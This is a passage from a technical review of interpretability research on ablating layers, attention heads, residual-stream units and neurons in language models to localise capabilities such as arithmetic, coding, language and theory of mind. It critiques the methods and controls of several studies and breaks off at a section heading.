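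The disagreement over depth could have several causes. Eyal and colleagues used much smaller models and scored the probabilities of answer options. When Song and colleagues removed layers, this scoring method made early layers look more important. Eyal and colleagues also repeated one layer at a time, while most of the successful repetitions in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* used blocks of several layers.

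In most other recent work, repeating layers in the middle of the network helps most, though the gains are small. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026), repeating layers 12 to 15 of a 28-layer Qwen model raised its average over 16 tasks by 0.55 points. Repeating layers 8 to 19 lowered it by 0.63, and repeating every layer lowered it by 27.73. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that the best four-layer blocks to repeat were usually in the middle of the models tested. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) reports an average gain of 1.67 points for a more elaborate scheme in Qwen3-4B, mostly on difficult questions that require knowledge, so the benefit again extends beyond mathematics.

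*There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) tested repetition on mathematics with stricter controls. Running nine of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers twice changed its GSM8K score from 89.4% to 91.4% and its MATH-500 score from 76.0% to 76.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. The paper also compared models trained with a repeated block to matching models trained on the same data without the repetition. Repetition raised the average score on the two tests from 44.2% to 48.3% for a model with 0.8 billion weights, but did not help models with 4 or 9 billion.

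Part of the small model's gain had little to do with mathematics. Small models often repeat themselves until they reach their length limit, and the extra pass helped this one finish its answers. A simple rule that made the model stop reasoning and give an answer raised the score of the version without the extra pass from 44% to 54%, a larger gain than the extra pass had produced. When Sukthanker and Cameron applied the rule to both versions and gave them the same computation budget, the version with the extra pass still led by 57.3% to 54.8%. The extra pass therefore improved the answers themselves, but by less than the original comparison suggested.

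## Switching off attention heads: task heads and heads that every task needs

Removing a layer of Llama-3.1-8B switches off 32 attention heads and an MLP block together, so a drop in mathematics performance doesn't show which of them mattered. Bair and colleagues searched for individual heads instead. In the same model, removing five of the 1,024 heads roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K but lowered the average of four general benchmarks by only about one point. The researchers also found a few heads in the first two layers whose removal harmed many tasks. They call these universal heads and excluded them from their results on specific tasks.

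### Removing many heads at once

A simple search removes each head in turn, finds the one whose removal does the most harm, and repeats the process with that head already removed. In a model with 1,024 heads, finding five this way takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 tests. Choosing the five heads whose removal did the most harm in the first round reduces this to 1,024. Bair and colleagues needed only 100 or 200 tests for most searches, because each test removed a random set of heads.

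They chose the sets so that every head was missing about equally often. For GSM8K on Llama-3.1-8B they used 100 sets of about 20 heads, so each head was missing from about two tests. They recorded the model's accuracy on 100 problems with each set removed, then looked for a number x for every head such that

accuracy in a test ≈ baseline accuracy + sum of x over the heads removed

A head with x = −0.3 costs 30 percentage points. With 1,024 unknowns and 100 tests, infinitely many solutions fit the results. Bair and colleagues therefore used lasso regression, which minimises

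(1 / 2M) × sum of squared errors + λ × sum of |x|

where M is the number of tests and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty drives most of the values to zero, and the heads with the most negative values are the ones selected. Mathematicians call this kind of reconstruction compressed sensing. Under ideal conditions, finding k important heads among N takes a number of tests that grows with k log(N/k) instead of N.

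For example, suppose a toy model with six heads has 80% accuracy when intact. Removing head B lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, and removing the other heads has no effect. Each of four tests removes three heads, and each head is removed in two of the tests.

| Test | Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 40% |
| 2 | A, D, E | 80% |
| 3 | B, D, F | 40% |
| 4 | C, E, F | 80% |

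Other explanations also fit these results exactly. For example, removing each of A, C, D and F could lower the score by 20 points, while removing E raises it by 40. The sizes of those effects add up to 120, compared with 40 if B alone is responsible, so the lasso selects B.

Minor heads are harder to identify. If removing E also lowers the score by 10 points, tests 2 and 4 give 70%. But the results would be the same if removing B lowered the score by 30 points and removing A and F lowered it by 10 each. Both explanations add up to a loss of 50 points. In every explanation with that total, B accounts for 30 to 40 points, but these four tests can't show which other heads matter.

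### When the effects don't add up

The search assumes that only a few heads matter for a task (sparsity) and that removing several heads lowers performance by about the sum of their separate effects (additivity). Bair and colleagues treat any interaction between heads as noise. Additivity fails when heads can back each other up. If A and C in the toy model could each do the other's job, only test 1, which removes both, would show a drop. Additive effects could produce all four results only if removing D, E or F improved the model.

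Removing a head sometimes improves a model. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched three models with about 3 billion weights for up to three heads whose removal would help with a task. They chose the heads using one set of problems and tested the removals on another. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 13.1 points in all 12 combinations of model and task.

They also prove that ordinary training can produce such heads in a simplified attention model. Suppose one input is useless for task 1 but should be multiplied by a for task 2. A model trained equally on both tasks learns to multiply it by a/2, and almost all of that weight ends up in a single head. If the head does nothing else, removing it eliminates the error on task 1 and doubles the error on task 2.

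*ProxySPEX* (2025) describes a search that estimates interactions between heads as well as their separate effects. On history questions from MMLU, the search chose better heads to keep in Llama-3.1-8B than a plain lasso did. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers.

Modelling interactions made little difference when Bair and colleagues looked for the strongest maths heads. Their own search used 300 tests over the whole model and found five heads that, when switched off, lowered the GSM8K score by 41.1 points. The interaction method used 500 tests on only three layers, and switching off the heads it found lowered the score by 41.9 points. The method's developers had used 5,000 tests for every three layers, so this wasn't a full trial of it.

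### Six models and four capabilities

Bair and colleagues tested three Llama and three Qwen models, all trained to follow instructions. They measured mathematics with GSM8K and coding with MBPP, a set of short Python problems. For swearing, they counted the swear words in a model's answers to 12 prompts and scaled the counts so that the intact model scored 100. In the fourth test, the models had to produce rhymes. The general score is the average accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC Challenge (hard school science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions).

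The table shows the average drop, in points, over three searches that each removed five heads. The percentages in brackets are shares of the intact model's score. The last column gives the range of drops in the general score across the four capabilities.

| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 (52%) | 11.7 (20%) | 80.0 | 18.3 (28%) | 0.5–2.7 |
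| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 (62%) | 10.4 (23%) | 36.0 | 20.1 (30%) | 0.7–1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 (69%) | 6.9 (21%) | 73.0 | 32.7 (79%) | 0.5–1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 (51%) | 36.0 (100%) | 32.6 | 30.1 (53%) | 0.2–2.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 (73%) | 34.9 (93%) | 61.2 | 27.7 (71%) | 0.3–3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 (50%) | 49.0 (91%) | 21.8 | 17.4 (60%) | 0.1–1.8 |

Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points and MBPP accuracy by 1.2, far less than removing the selected heads. Replacing the maths heads' outputs with their averages, instead of with zero, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 36.3 points, so the result doesn't depend much on using zero.

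When accuracy losses are measured relative to each model's starting score, the GSM8K results don't support Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models concentrate their capabilities in fewer heads. Among the Llama models, the smallest lost the largest share of its accuracy and the largest lost the smallest share. The Qwen models show no consistent trend.

The swearing results are harder to interpret. The prompts ask, for example, which swear words a parent should stop a child from using. A damaged model that declined to list them would score the same as one that had lost the vocabulary. The results also varied widely between searches, with standard deviations of about 30 points in the two larger Qwen models.

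### Two heads that fetch numbers

Heads that Bair and colleagues found with one maths test also mattered for another. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the heads found with GSM8K lowered the score on Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations with short answers, by 60.2 points. Switching off the heads found with Arithmetic lowered the Arithmetic score by 67.2 points and the GSM8K score by 37.2. Switching off five random heads made almost no difference to the Arithmetic score. The large drops on Arithmetic largely answer the objection that GSM8K scores fall only because its solutions are long.

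The smallest Llama model behaved differently. Switching off its GSM8K heads lowered its score by 22.8 points on GSM8K but by only 2.0 on Arithmetic, so the model's bare calculations hardly depend on those heads. The published lists of heads for the two tests have none in common.

Most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B came from two heads, L16H21 and L15H13. L16H21 means head 21 in layer 16, with both counted from zero. Removing only these two heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 35 points.

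Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found the same pair of heads in Llama-3-8B, the model's predecessor. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they applied activation patching to calculations such as "226 − 68 =". L16H21 attends to the first number and L15H13 to the second, and both copy that information to the last position in the prompt. MLP neurons in the middle and later layers then produce the answer there.

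Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found the same two heads, L15H13 and L16H21, by a different method. They built a restricted version of Llama-3-8B in which only layers 15 and 16 could bring information about the numbers to the last position. On sums of three numbers, it kept 95.5% accuracy after they removed 59 of those layers' 64 heads. The five remaining heads included both L15H13 and L16H21. After they had removed two of the other four, removing L15H13 lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 8.5%.

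Three methods are unlikely to agree on these two heads by accident. But the heads seem to fetch numbers, and the general benchmarks can't distinguish this from doing mathematics. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Quirke found that L16H21 was the most selective head for questions about clock times, and L15H13 ranked fifth for questions about which of two dates comes first. Neither was among the top five for plain arithmetic. Removing L15H13 lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.79 nats on the date questions and by 0.72 on another of the six kinds of question. A head that fetches numbers doesn't necessarily carry information about which operation to use, such as addition or subtraction, so that needs a separate test.

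### Different searches find different lists

The rest of each list is much less certain. Bair and colleagues removed every head one at a time, treated the resulting top heads as the right answer, and measured how many of them their method recovered for GSM8K. It found a third of the top five on average with 100 tests, and just over half with 300. They explain that only two heads matter much here, so the other three places go to heads with small effects that the search can't rank reliably. The toy model had the same problem once removing E lowered the score by 10 points.

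Bair and colleagues compared four searches of Llama-3.1-8B: the greedy search, its shorter version, and compressed sensing with and without balanced sets. All four found the same strongest heads, which were L15H13 and L16H21 for GSM8K, L24H31 for coding, L11H2 for swearing and L0H29 for rhyming. In one of the balanced searches, removing the top-ranked swearing head reduced the number of swear words by 81.8%, and removing all five swearing heads reduced it by 85.4%.

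The top-ranked rhyming head, L0H29, is in the model's first layer. Removing it lowered the rhyming score by 18.6 points and the general score by only 0.2, so a layer that all text processing requires can contain a task-specific head.

The full greedy search can also find more damaging lists than compressed sensing does. On GSM8K, removing the five heads it found lowered the score by 55.4 points, compared with an average of 40.6 points for compressed sensing with 100 tests. The saving in computation depends on already knowing how many sets to use and how many heads to remove at a time. Bair and colleagues recommend trying three values of each, and running all nine searches separately would take 1,800 tests, more than it takes to remove each head once.

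### Universal heads

Some heads, called universal heads, appeared in the searches for different tasks. Bair and colleagues found them in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, always in the first or second layer, where damage can spread to all later layers. They took these heads off the task lists and measured them separately. The table shows the change in score, in points, after switching off one head.

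| Head removed | GSM8K | MBPP | HellaSwag | MMLU | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1H29, Llama-3.1-8B | −77.3 | −58.4 | −49.3 | −44.8 | −0.25 | +0.8 |
| L1H31, Llama-3.1-8B | −77.2 | −13.6 | −47.8 | −0.2 | −16.7 | +0.8 |
| L0H23, Llama-3.2-3B | −2.9 | −34.8 | −37.6 | −0.3 | −18.7 | −0.9 |

Without L1H29, Llama-3.1-8B solved almost no GSM8K problems and no MBPP problems, and its MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. On GSM8K, it often repeated one sentence from its working. On MBPP, it always wrote a function that checks whether a number is prime, whatever the question.

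Yet the model's average score for swearing and rhyming rose by 0.3 points. A model that can still understand a request for rhymes and supply them hasn't lost all ability to process text. If Bair and colleagues had tested only those two abilities, they would have had no reason to call L1H29 universal. The swearing prompts are a sentence or two long, so the head may matter more for longer prompts, but they didn't test this.

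L1H31 is even less universal. Removing it lowered GSM8K accuracy as drastically as removing L1H29, but MMLU accuracy hardly changed. L0H23 in the 3-billion-weight Llama matters for coding and for choosing the continuation of a passage, but much less for mathematics or MMLU. These heads are better described as shared by several tasks, and the set of tasks differs from head to head.

Some of these heads may play a role involving the marker at the start of the text. Many attention heads give most of their attention to this marker, which is called an attention sink. Bair and colleagues found that L0H31, another universal head in Llama-3.1-8B, attends overwhelmingly to the marker and may help establish this pattern. When Mamidanna and colleagues stopped tokens from attending to the marker, the model's arithmetic collapsed.

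Excluding the universal heads makes the remaining lists look more specific, because it removes the heads that would have damaged other tasks when switched off. Bair and colleagues say that their search doesn't explicitly look for heads that affect only one task, which is true of the regression but not of the filtering that follows it. They don't give a numerical threshold for calling a head universal.

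Some shared heads may have passed the filter. Qwen-2.5-7B had the largest drop in mathematics, 60.5 points, but four of the five GSM8K heads listed for it are in the first two layers. One of these four, L0H25, is also on the model's rhyming list. In Quirke's experiments on the same model, L0H25 ranked first for recalling facts, and L0H0, another of the four, ranked first for clock times. Qwen's drop is therefore weaker evidence of heads specific to mathematics than the 40.6-point drop in Llama-3.1-8B.

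### When answer format looks like knowledge

Bair and colleagues also looked for heads behind hazardous knowledge, using WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause serious harm. In Llama-3.1-8B they found little to remove, and taking out five heads lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points in any subject.

The smaller models seemed to store this knowledge in one place. Removing L0H14 from Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.5% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other two subjects also fell to about chance, while GSM8K accuracy fell by only 1.3 points and HellaSwag accuracy by 1.5. An engineer might conclude that removing this one head had erased the model's knowledge of dangerous biology.

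But accuracy also fell from 60.4% to 23.7% on MMLU, which covers subjects from law to astronomy. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head handles the question format that MMLU and WMDP share. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, which also tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, rose by 0.4 points. Scoring may explain the difference. In the standard versions of these tests, the model answers MMLU and WMDP questions with the letter of an option, but ARC Challenge is scored by comparing the probabilities of the options' full text. Without the head, the model may retain the knowledge but be unable to match an answer to its letter.

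L0H16 in the same model and L0H22 in the 1-billion-weight Llama had similar effects. Such a head meets the usual definition of a capability-specific component, since removing it ruins performance on one group of tests and spares most others, but the experimenter has named the wrong capability. This mistake is most likely when every test of an ability has the same format and the control tests have different ones.

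Asking the WMDP questions in another format would show whether switching off the head had removed the knowledge. If the model could still explain the biology in free text, the head would be specific to lettered answers. Testing the maths heads on both GSM8K and Arithmetic was a similar check, because the two tests require different kinds of answer.

### What the general score can hide

Every benchmark in the general score has the model choose among given answers, and none measures the loss on ordinary prose. Switching off a head could make the model's writing worse, or its next-word predictions less confident, without changing which option it picks. Random guessing also scores 25% on most of these tests and 50% on BoolQ, so general damage has less room to lower these scores than to lower the GSM8K score.

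The general score is an average of four benchmarks, so it can hide larger drops on individual ones. Removing the coding heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered the general score by 3.7 points, but MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.6 points while HellaSwag accuracy fell by 9.1. The HellaSwag result matters most for telling coding from general language processing, because that benchmark comes closest of the four to predicting ordinary text. Removing the rhyming heads from the same model lowered HellaSwag accuracy by 9.9 points. The control results for mathematics are better, with drops of 0.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.8 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

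A double dissociation between two baseline heads in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B shows that the four benchmarks don't measure a single general ability. Removing L0H14 lowered the MMLU score by 36.7 points and the HellaSwag score by 1.5, while removing L0H23 lowered MMLU by 0.3 and HellaSwag by 37.6.

A universal head can look specific to one task even when the general score is checked. Removing L0H27 from Qwen-2.5-14B lowered the average score by 19.7 points on two maths tests and by 44.5 on two coding tests. It lowered the general score by only 1.9, less than the 2.2 points lost when Bair and colleagues removed the model's coding heads. Without the maths results, anyone who searched with coding problems and checked the general score would have called L0H27 a coding head.

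The four capabilities could therefore serve as controls for one another. Bair and colleagues' detailed results show how removing each list of heads affects its own capability and the general benchmarks, but not the other three capabilities. Removing the maths heads and testing the model on code would be particularly useful, because both tasks require long, exact answers. Measuring loss on ordinary prose and reporting the worst control result next to the average would also make the comparison stricter.

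### Necessary, but not sufficient

Bair and colleagues say that the heads they identified are necessary for a task but not sufficient. They call the experiments supporting this claim preliminary and give no figures. Models that kept only these heads performed poorly, but this may be partly because zeroing most heads gives the rest of the model unfamiliar inputs.

Nikankin and colleagues found that a few heads can be enough for arithmetic if the outputs of the other heads are replaced with their averages over arithmetic prompts. In Llama-3-8B, keeping six heads and all the MLP blocks preserved about 97% of the model's performance on addition, subtraction and division, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90%. The averages still contain whatever all arithmetic prompts have in common, so the six heads only have to supply the details of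 a particular calculation.

Those prompts also contain only the calculation. The restricted model that Mamidanna and colleagues built from Llama-3-8B did well on bare sums and on questions worded like "What is the sum of" two numbers. But when asked how many cookies John and Jane have together, it correctly answered only 0.5% of the questions that the full model got right, although the addition was the same. GSM8K problems are longer versions of the cookie question, so solving them must also depend on components that work out which numbers to add. A search for the heads whose removal does the most damage may miss these components if the model has backups for them.

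## Contrasting two sets of stimuli to find selective units

Bair and colleagues set aside the heads that many tasks needed. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for the units that a model needs to process language at all. They used a contrast localiser, a procedure from brain imaging that compares responses to two sets of stimuli. It chooses units by their activations, without measuring what happens when they are missing. The method worked well for language. When researchers applied it to mathematics and to theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe and want), the units it chose often mattered no more than the controls.

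### From brain scans to language models

Neuroscientists identify a person's language areas by what they respond to, not by their exact position in the brain. A volunteer in a scanner reads sentences and strings of made-up words. Both involve looking at letters, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. Subtracting the response to made-up words from the response to sentences should remove what they share, and the regions that remain make up the language network. People with damage confined to these regions have severe trouble with language but can still largely reason and do arithmetic.

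AlKhamissi and colleagues took 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, such as "polved" and "ummosite", from this research. A unit in their study is one of the numbers in the residual stream as it leaves a particular layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers, which makes 131,072 units. For each one they calculated Welch's t-statistic:

t = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

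Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activation on the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. They selected the units with the highest positive values, from the top 0.125% to the top 1%, and set them to zero.

Zeroing a unit of the residual stream deletes everything that the token's embedding and all the layers so far have written to it, whereas zeroing a head or an MLP neuron deletes only what that component adds to the stream. Later layers can write to the unit again.

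### Removing the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten models on two sets of grammar tests, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, which covers broader language understanding. As a control, they removed the same number of units at random from the rest of the model, with three draws for each model. The table gives average scores across the three benchmarks for five of the models.

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
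|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |

The damage is close to total in some models. On BLiMP, a model must pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing gives 50%. Llama-2-7B fell from 85.6% to 56.0%, losing 83% of its accuracy above guessing. Without its top 1% of language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", though it still finished the saying correctly when a random 1% was removed instead.

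The units also responded more to new sentences than to scrambled words, grammatical sentences filled with non-words, equations or C++ code. But removing units that respond mainly to language may harm other abilities too. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without these units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task given in words. The units are generic components, as one would expect from a contrast between readable and unreadable text.

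By contrast, disabling the language neurons that Han and colleagues found hardly affected other domains. The way they chose the neurons probably explains much of this difference. Both texts in each of their pairs were well-formed English, so a neuron that the model needs to process any sentence would score low. The same neuron could score very high in a comparison of sentences with non-words, which differ in almost everything that makes text readable. Han and colleagues also studied MLP neurons, which are much narrower targets than positions in the residual stream.

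### Hard sums and false beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues then borrowed localisers for two other brain networks. To find the counterpart of the multiple-demand network, which becomes more active as a task gets harder, they compared 100 sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 sums using numbers between 1 and 20. For theory of mind, they had only ten stories of each kind. In the target stories, a character holds a false belief. In one, for example, a family leaves a tied game and doesn't know that it later ended 5–3. In the control stories, a photograph, map or text gives outdated information, so the reader must track something false without thinking about anyone's mind.

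They reported specialised units for mathematics in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four. Removing the selected 1% of units from Phi-3.5-mini lowered its score on a multiple-choice version of MATH from 40.3% to 32.1%, while removing random units gave 41.6%. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the selected units lowered the score from 48.8% to 39.8%, but removing random units lowered it to 39.4%. Two other models, Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B, scored at or near the 25% expected from guessing before any units were removed, so their scores could hardly have dropped further.

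The theory-of-mind test, ToMi, has a further problem. Its stories describe someone moving an object, and the model must say where a character thinks the object is. The right answer is the old place if the character was away during the move (a false belief) and the new place if the character was watching (a true belief). Removing the selected units from Llama-2-13B lowered accuracy on false beliefs by 14.3 points, compared with 3.8 for random units. On true beliefs, removing the selected units raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random units lowered it by 10.4. Averaged over both kinds of question, accuracy fell by 6.4 points without the selected units and 7.1 without the random ones.

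A model that had lost its theory of mind might well always name the object's current place, which is the wrong answer for false beliefs and the right one for true beliefs. But other damage can have the same effect. In Phi-3.5-mini, removing either the selected units or random ones lowered accuracy on false beliefs from 50.7% to 17.8% and raised accuracy on true beliefs from 86.4% to over 96%.

### When the control units matter more

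Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied the same two localisers to 11 language models and five vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models had 3 to 90 billion weights. Besides the top 1% of units by t-value, they removed the bottom 1% and 15 random sets. They evaluated the models on three false-belief tests and three benchmarks of mathematical and visual reasoning.

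Overall, removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than removing the controls. On MATH, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing either the top units or random ones. On average, the units chosen by the maths localiser also mattered more in all three false-belief tests of theory of mind than those chosen by the theory-of-mind localiser. Jamaa and colleagues doubt that these localisers find the units that cause a model's performance, and they recommend broader sets of stimuli.

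The answer format may account for part of this. In all six tests, the models had to write the letter of the chosen option, and Bair and colleagues found heads whose removal seems to destroy just this ability. If the maths localiser selected units that help with lettered answers, removing them would lower theory-of-mind scores for a reason unrelated to beliefs. Jamaa and colleagues also used only the false-belief questions from ToMi, so if removing units made a model tend to name the object's current location, this would look like a loss of theory of mind.

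They describe the bottom units as the least active, but the t-statistic doesn't measure how active a unit is. The table shows four invented units, each measured on 100 hard sums and 100 easy ones.

| Unit | Mean on hard sums | Mean on easy sums | Standard deviation | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −14.1 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

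The localiser ranks A highest. C has the same difference between its means but ranks lower because its activation varies more. B, which is three times as active on easy sums as on hard ones, ranks lowest but could well be useful for arithmetic. The result on MATH therefore doesn't show that inactive units are important, since it may only reflect the importance of some units that are more active on easy sums.

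Choosing the units with t closest to zero would avoid this, but it would pick D, by far the most active of the four. Setting D to zero removes a value of about 50 that later layers nearly always receive. The model could need a unit like this to process any text, and no contrast between two kinds of sum would select it.

### Why strong activation need not mean importance

The effect of removing a unit is roughly its activation multiplied by the gradient of the model's score, as in attribution patching, but the localiser does not use the gradient. Removing a unit with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01 changes the score by about 0.05, while removing one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 2 changes it by about 1.

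The contrast also picks up every other difference between the two sets, including irrelevant ones. Hard sums have longer numbers than easy sums, and stories about false beliefs mention people more than stories about outdated photographs do. A unit that detects three-digit numbers or people's names could score highly even if the model doesn't use it for calculation or reasoning about beliefs.

With few stimuli, more such units appear by chance. If no unit truly distinguished ten stories of one kind from ten of the other, about 1% of units would still have t-values above 2.55. A rule that takes the top 1% selects the same number of units even if none of them is selective. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the theory-of-mind units were more scattered across layers than the others, and suspect that the small number of stories was the cause.

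*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compares two ways of choosing language-specific neurons in Llama-2-7B. LAPE, which Christ and colleagues had tried for mathematics, chooses MLP neurons that are active mainly on one language. The other method works backwards from the model's output score, dividing it among the neurons, and chooses those that contribute heavily to some predictions in one language but not in others. The table shows accuracy (%) after removing the neurons each method chose for Vietnamese.

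| Neurons removed | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Chosen by activity | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Chosen by contribution | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

Removing the neurons that were active mainly on Vietnamese did not change the Vietnamese score, and it did less harm than removing random neurons. This may be because a neuron that is inactive on most text contributes little to most predictions.

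The neurons chosen by their contribution clearly mattered, but they weren't very specific to Vietnamese. Removing them eliminated all of the model's accuracy above the 25% that guessing gives on each test in Vietnamese, two-thirds of it in Chinese and half of it in English. The method failed for Chinese, since removing the neurons it chose lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, while removing random neurons lowered it by 3.1.

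The choice of measure can also change which language appears to have its own neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, first ranked MLP neurons by activation multiplied by gradient. In all 17 models they tested, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss significantly more on Chinese than on English. Removing the English neurons raised the loss significantly more on English in only five. In nine models, they instead ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the languages, and each effect was significant in seven. Someone who used only the first measure might conclude that models have neurons for Chinese but usually none for English.

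### A larger test of theory of mind

Ten stories of each kind may be too few. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had GPT-5 write 1,400 stimuli modelled on earlier brain-imaging experiments. They wanted to know whether language models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words).

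Some of Tsvilodub and colleagues' contrasts are much more closely matched than those in the earlier studies. In one pair, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he now has. Both questions follow the same story, so a unit that merely detects people or money would respond the same way to both. The researchers recorded activations at the last token before the answer, after the model had processed the question.

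They applied eight localisers, which differed in their stimuli and statistics, to 20 models. For each localiser, they removed the units that responded significantly differently to the two conditions, up to 1% of the total. They ranked units by absolute t-value, so their selection could include units like B as well as A. Their control network contained the same number of units, taken from those with t-values closest to zero, like D.

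They made six predictions and tested them with a regression over all models and localisers. They measured general linguistic ability with BLiMP and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The estimates below are regression coefficients, not percentage points, and positive values mean a drop in performance or a larger drop. Each credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the regression model and the data.

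| Prediction about removing the theory-of-mind units | Estimate | 95% credible interval | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lowers theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | Yes |
| It lowers them more than removing the control units does | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | Yes |
| It lowers pragmatics scores | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | Yes |
| It lowers them more than removing the control units does | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Yes |
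| It doesn't lower general linguistic scores | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | Yes, by their criterion |
| It lowers pragmatics scores more than general linguistic scores | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | No |

The first four results show that the selected units matter for both abilities, and slightly more than the control units do. Subtracting 0.06 from 0.25 leaves 0.19 for the control units, so removing units that didn't distinguish between the conditions did about three-quarters as much harm as removing the selected ones.

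The fifth prediction counts as supported because the interval for general linguistic ability includes zero. But the interval also includes 0.25, the estimated drop in theory of mind, so the data are compatible both with no linguistic damage and with as much damage as to theory of mind. The failure of the sixth prediction matters more for specificity, because Tsvilodub and colleagues could not show that the units matter more for pragmatics than for language in general, although the estimate was in that direction.

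Only the localisers built from stories about beliefs and from economic games did credibly more harm than their controls. The localiser built from ironic, deceitful and literal remarks did not, even though its subject is closest to pragmatics. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling.

In a further check on some of the models, removing the selected units harmed entity tracking, which is following where things are as they move during a text, about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. Most stories about false beliefs require entity tracking, since the reader has to remember both where the object was and where it is now. The shared units may therefore track objects and their locations, and theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning may both depend on this tracking.

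### A shared core and language-specific weights

A contrast between languages can separate what they share from what is peculiar to each. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, attempted this with individual weights in six models of about 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese and French, separately, and scored every weight for each language:

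importance of a weight = its size × sum of the sizes of its gradients during training

They added a weight's three scores together and called the top 1% the shared core. To find language-specific weights, they converted the scores into percentile ranks between 0 and 1:

specificity for English = rank for English − higher of the ranks for Chinese and French

They again took the top 1%, with equal shares from each layer and type of weight matrix, and set the selected weights to zero.

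When Cui and colleagues removed the shared core from Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on English Wikipedia text rose from 6.75 to 3,792,672.75, an increase in loss of about 13.2 nats. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model's perplexity was about 25 times higher, so it must have been giving high probabilities to wrong tokens. Cui and colleagues report no perplexity figures for the language-specific weights, stating only that the impairments were more selective and that the models still worked overall.

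The two formulas don't quite match the names of the sets. The core can include weights that matter for only one language, because a weight that scores 9 for Chinese and 0 for the other two languages has a higher total than one that scores 2 for all three. The specificity score can favor a weight over one that matters much more for the same language. For example, a weight that ranks at 0.60 for English and 0.10 for the others scores 0.50, while one that ranks at 0.99 for English and 0.70 for Chinese scores at most 0.29. Unlike MathNeuro's subtraction of one list from another, this score doesn't require a weight to be near the top for its own language. The milder damage may therefore be partly because the language-specific weights are less important for any language.

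Cui and colleagues also used the models' internal vectors to predict the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native languages. Removing the core lowered the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60.32%. Removing language-specific weights had smaller effects, which were strongest for native speakers of the matching language. This match with the listener's language is better evidence of specialisation than the perplexity result, because it compares lesions of the same size in the same model. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of removing the core could partly reflect the model's general collapse.

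### What each control rules out

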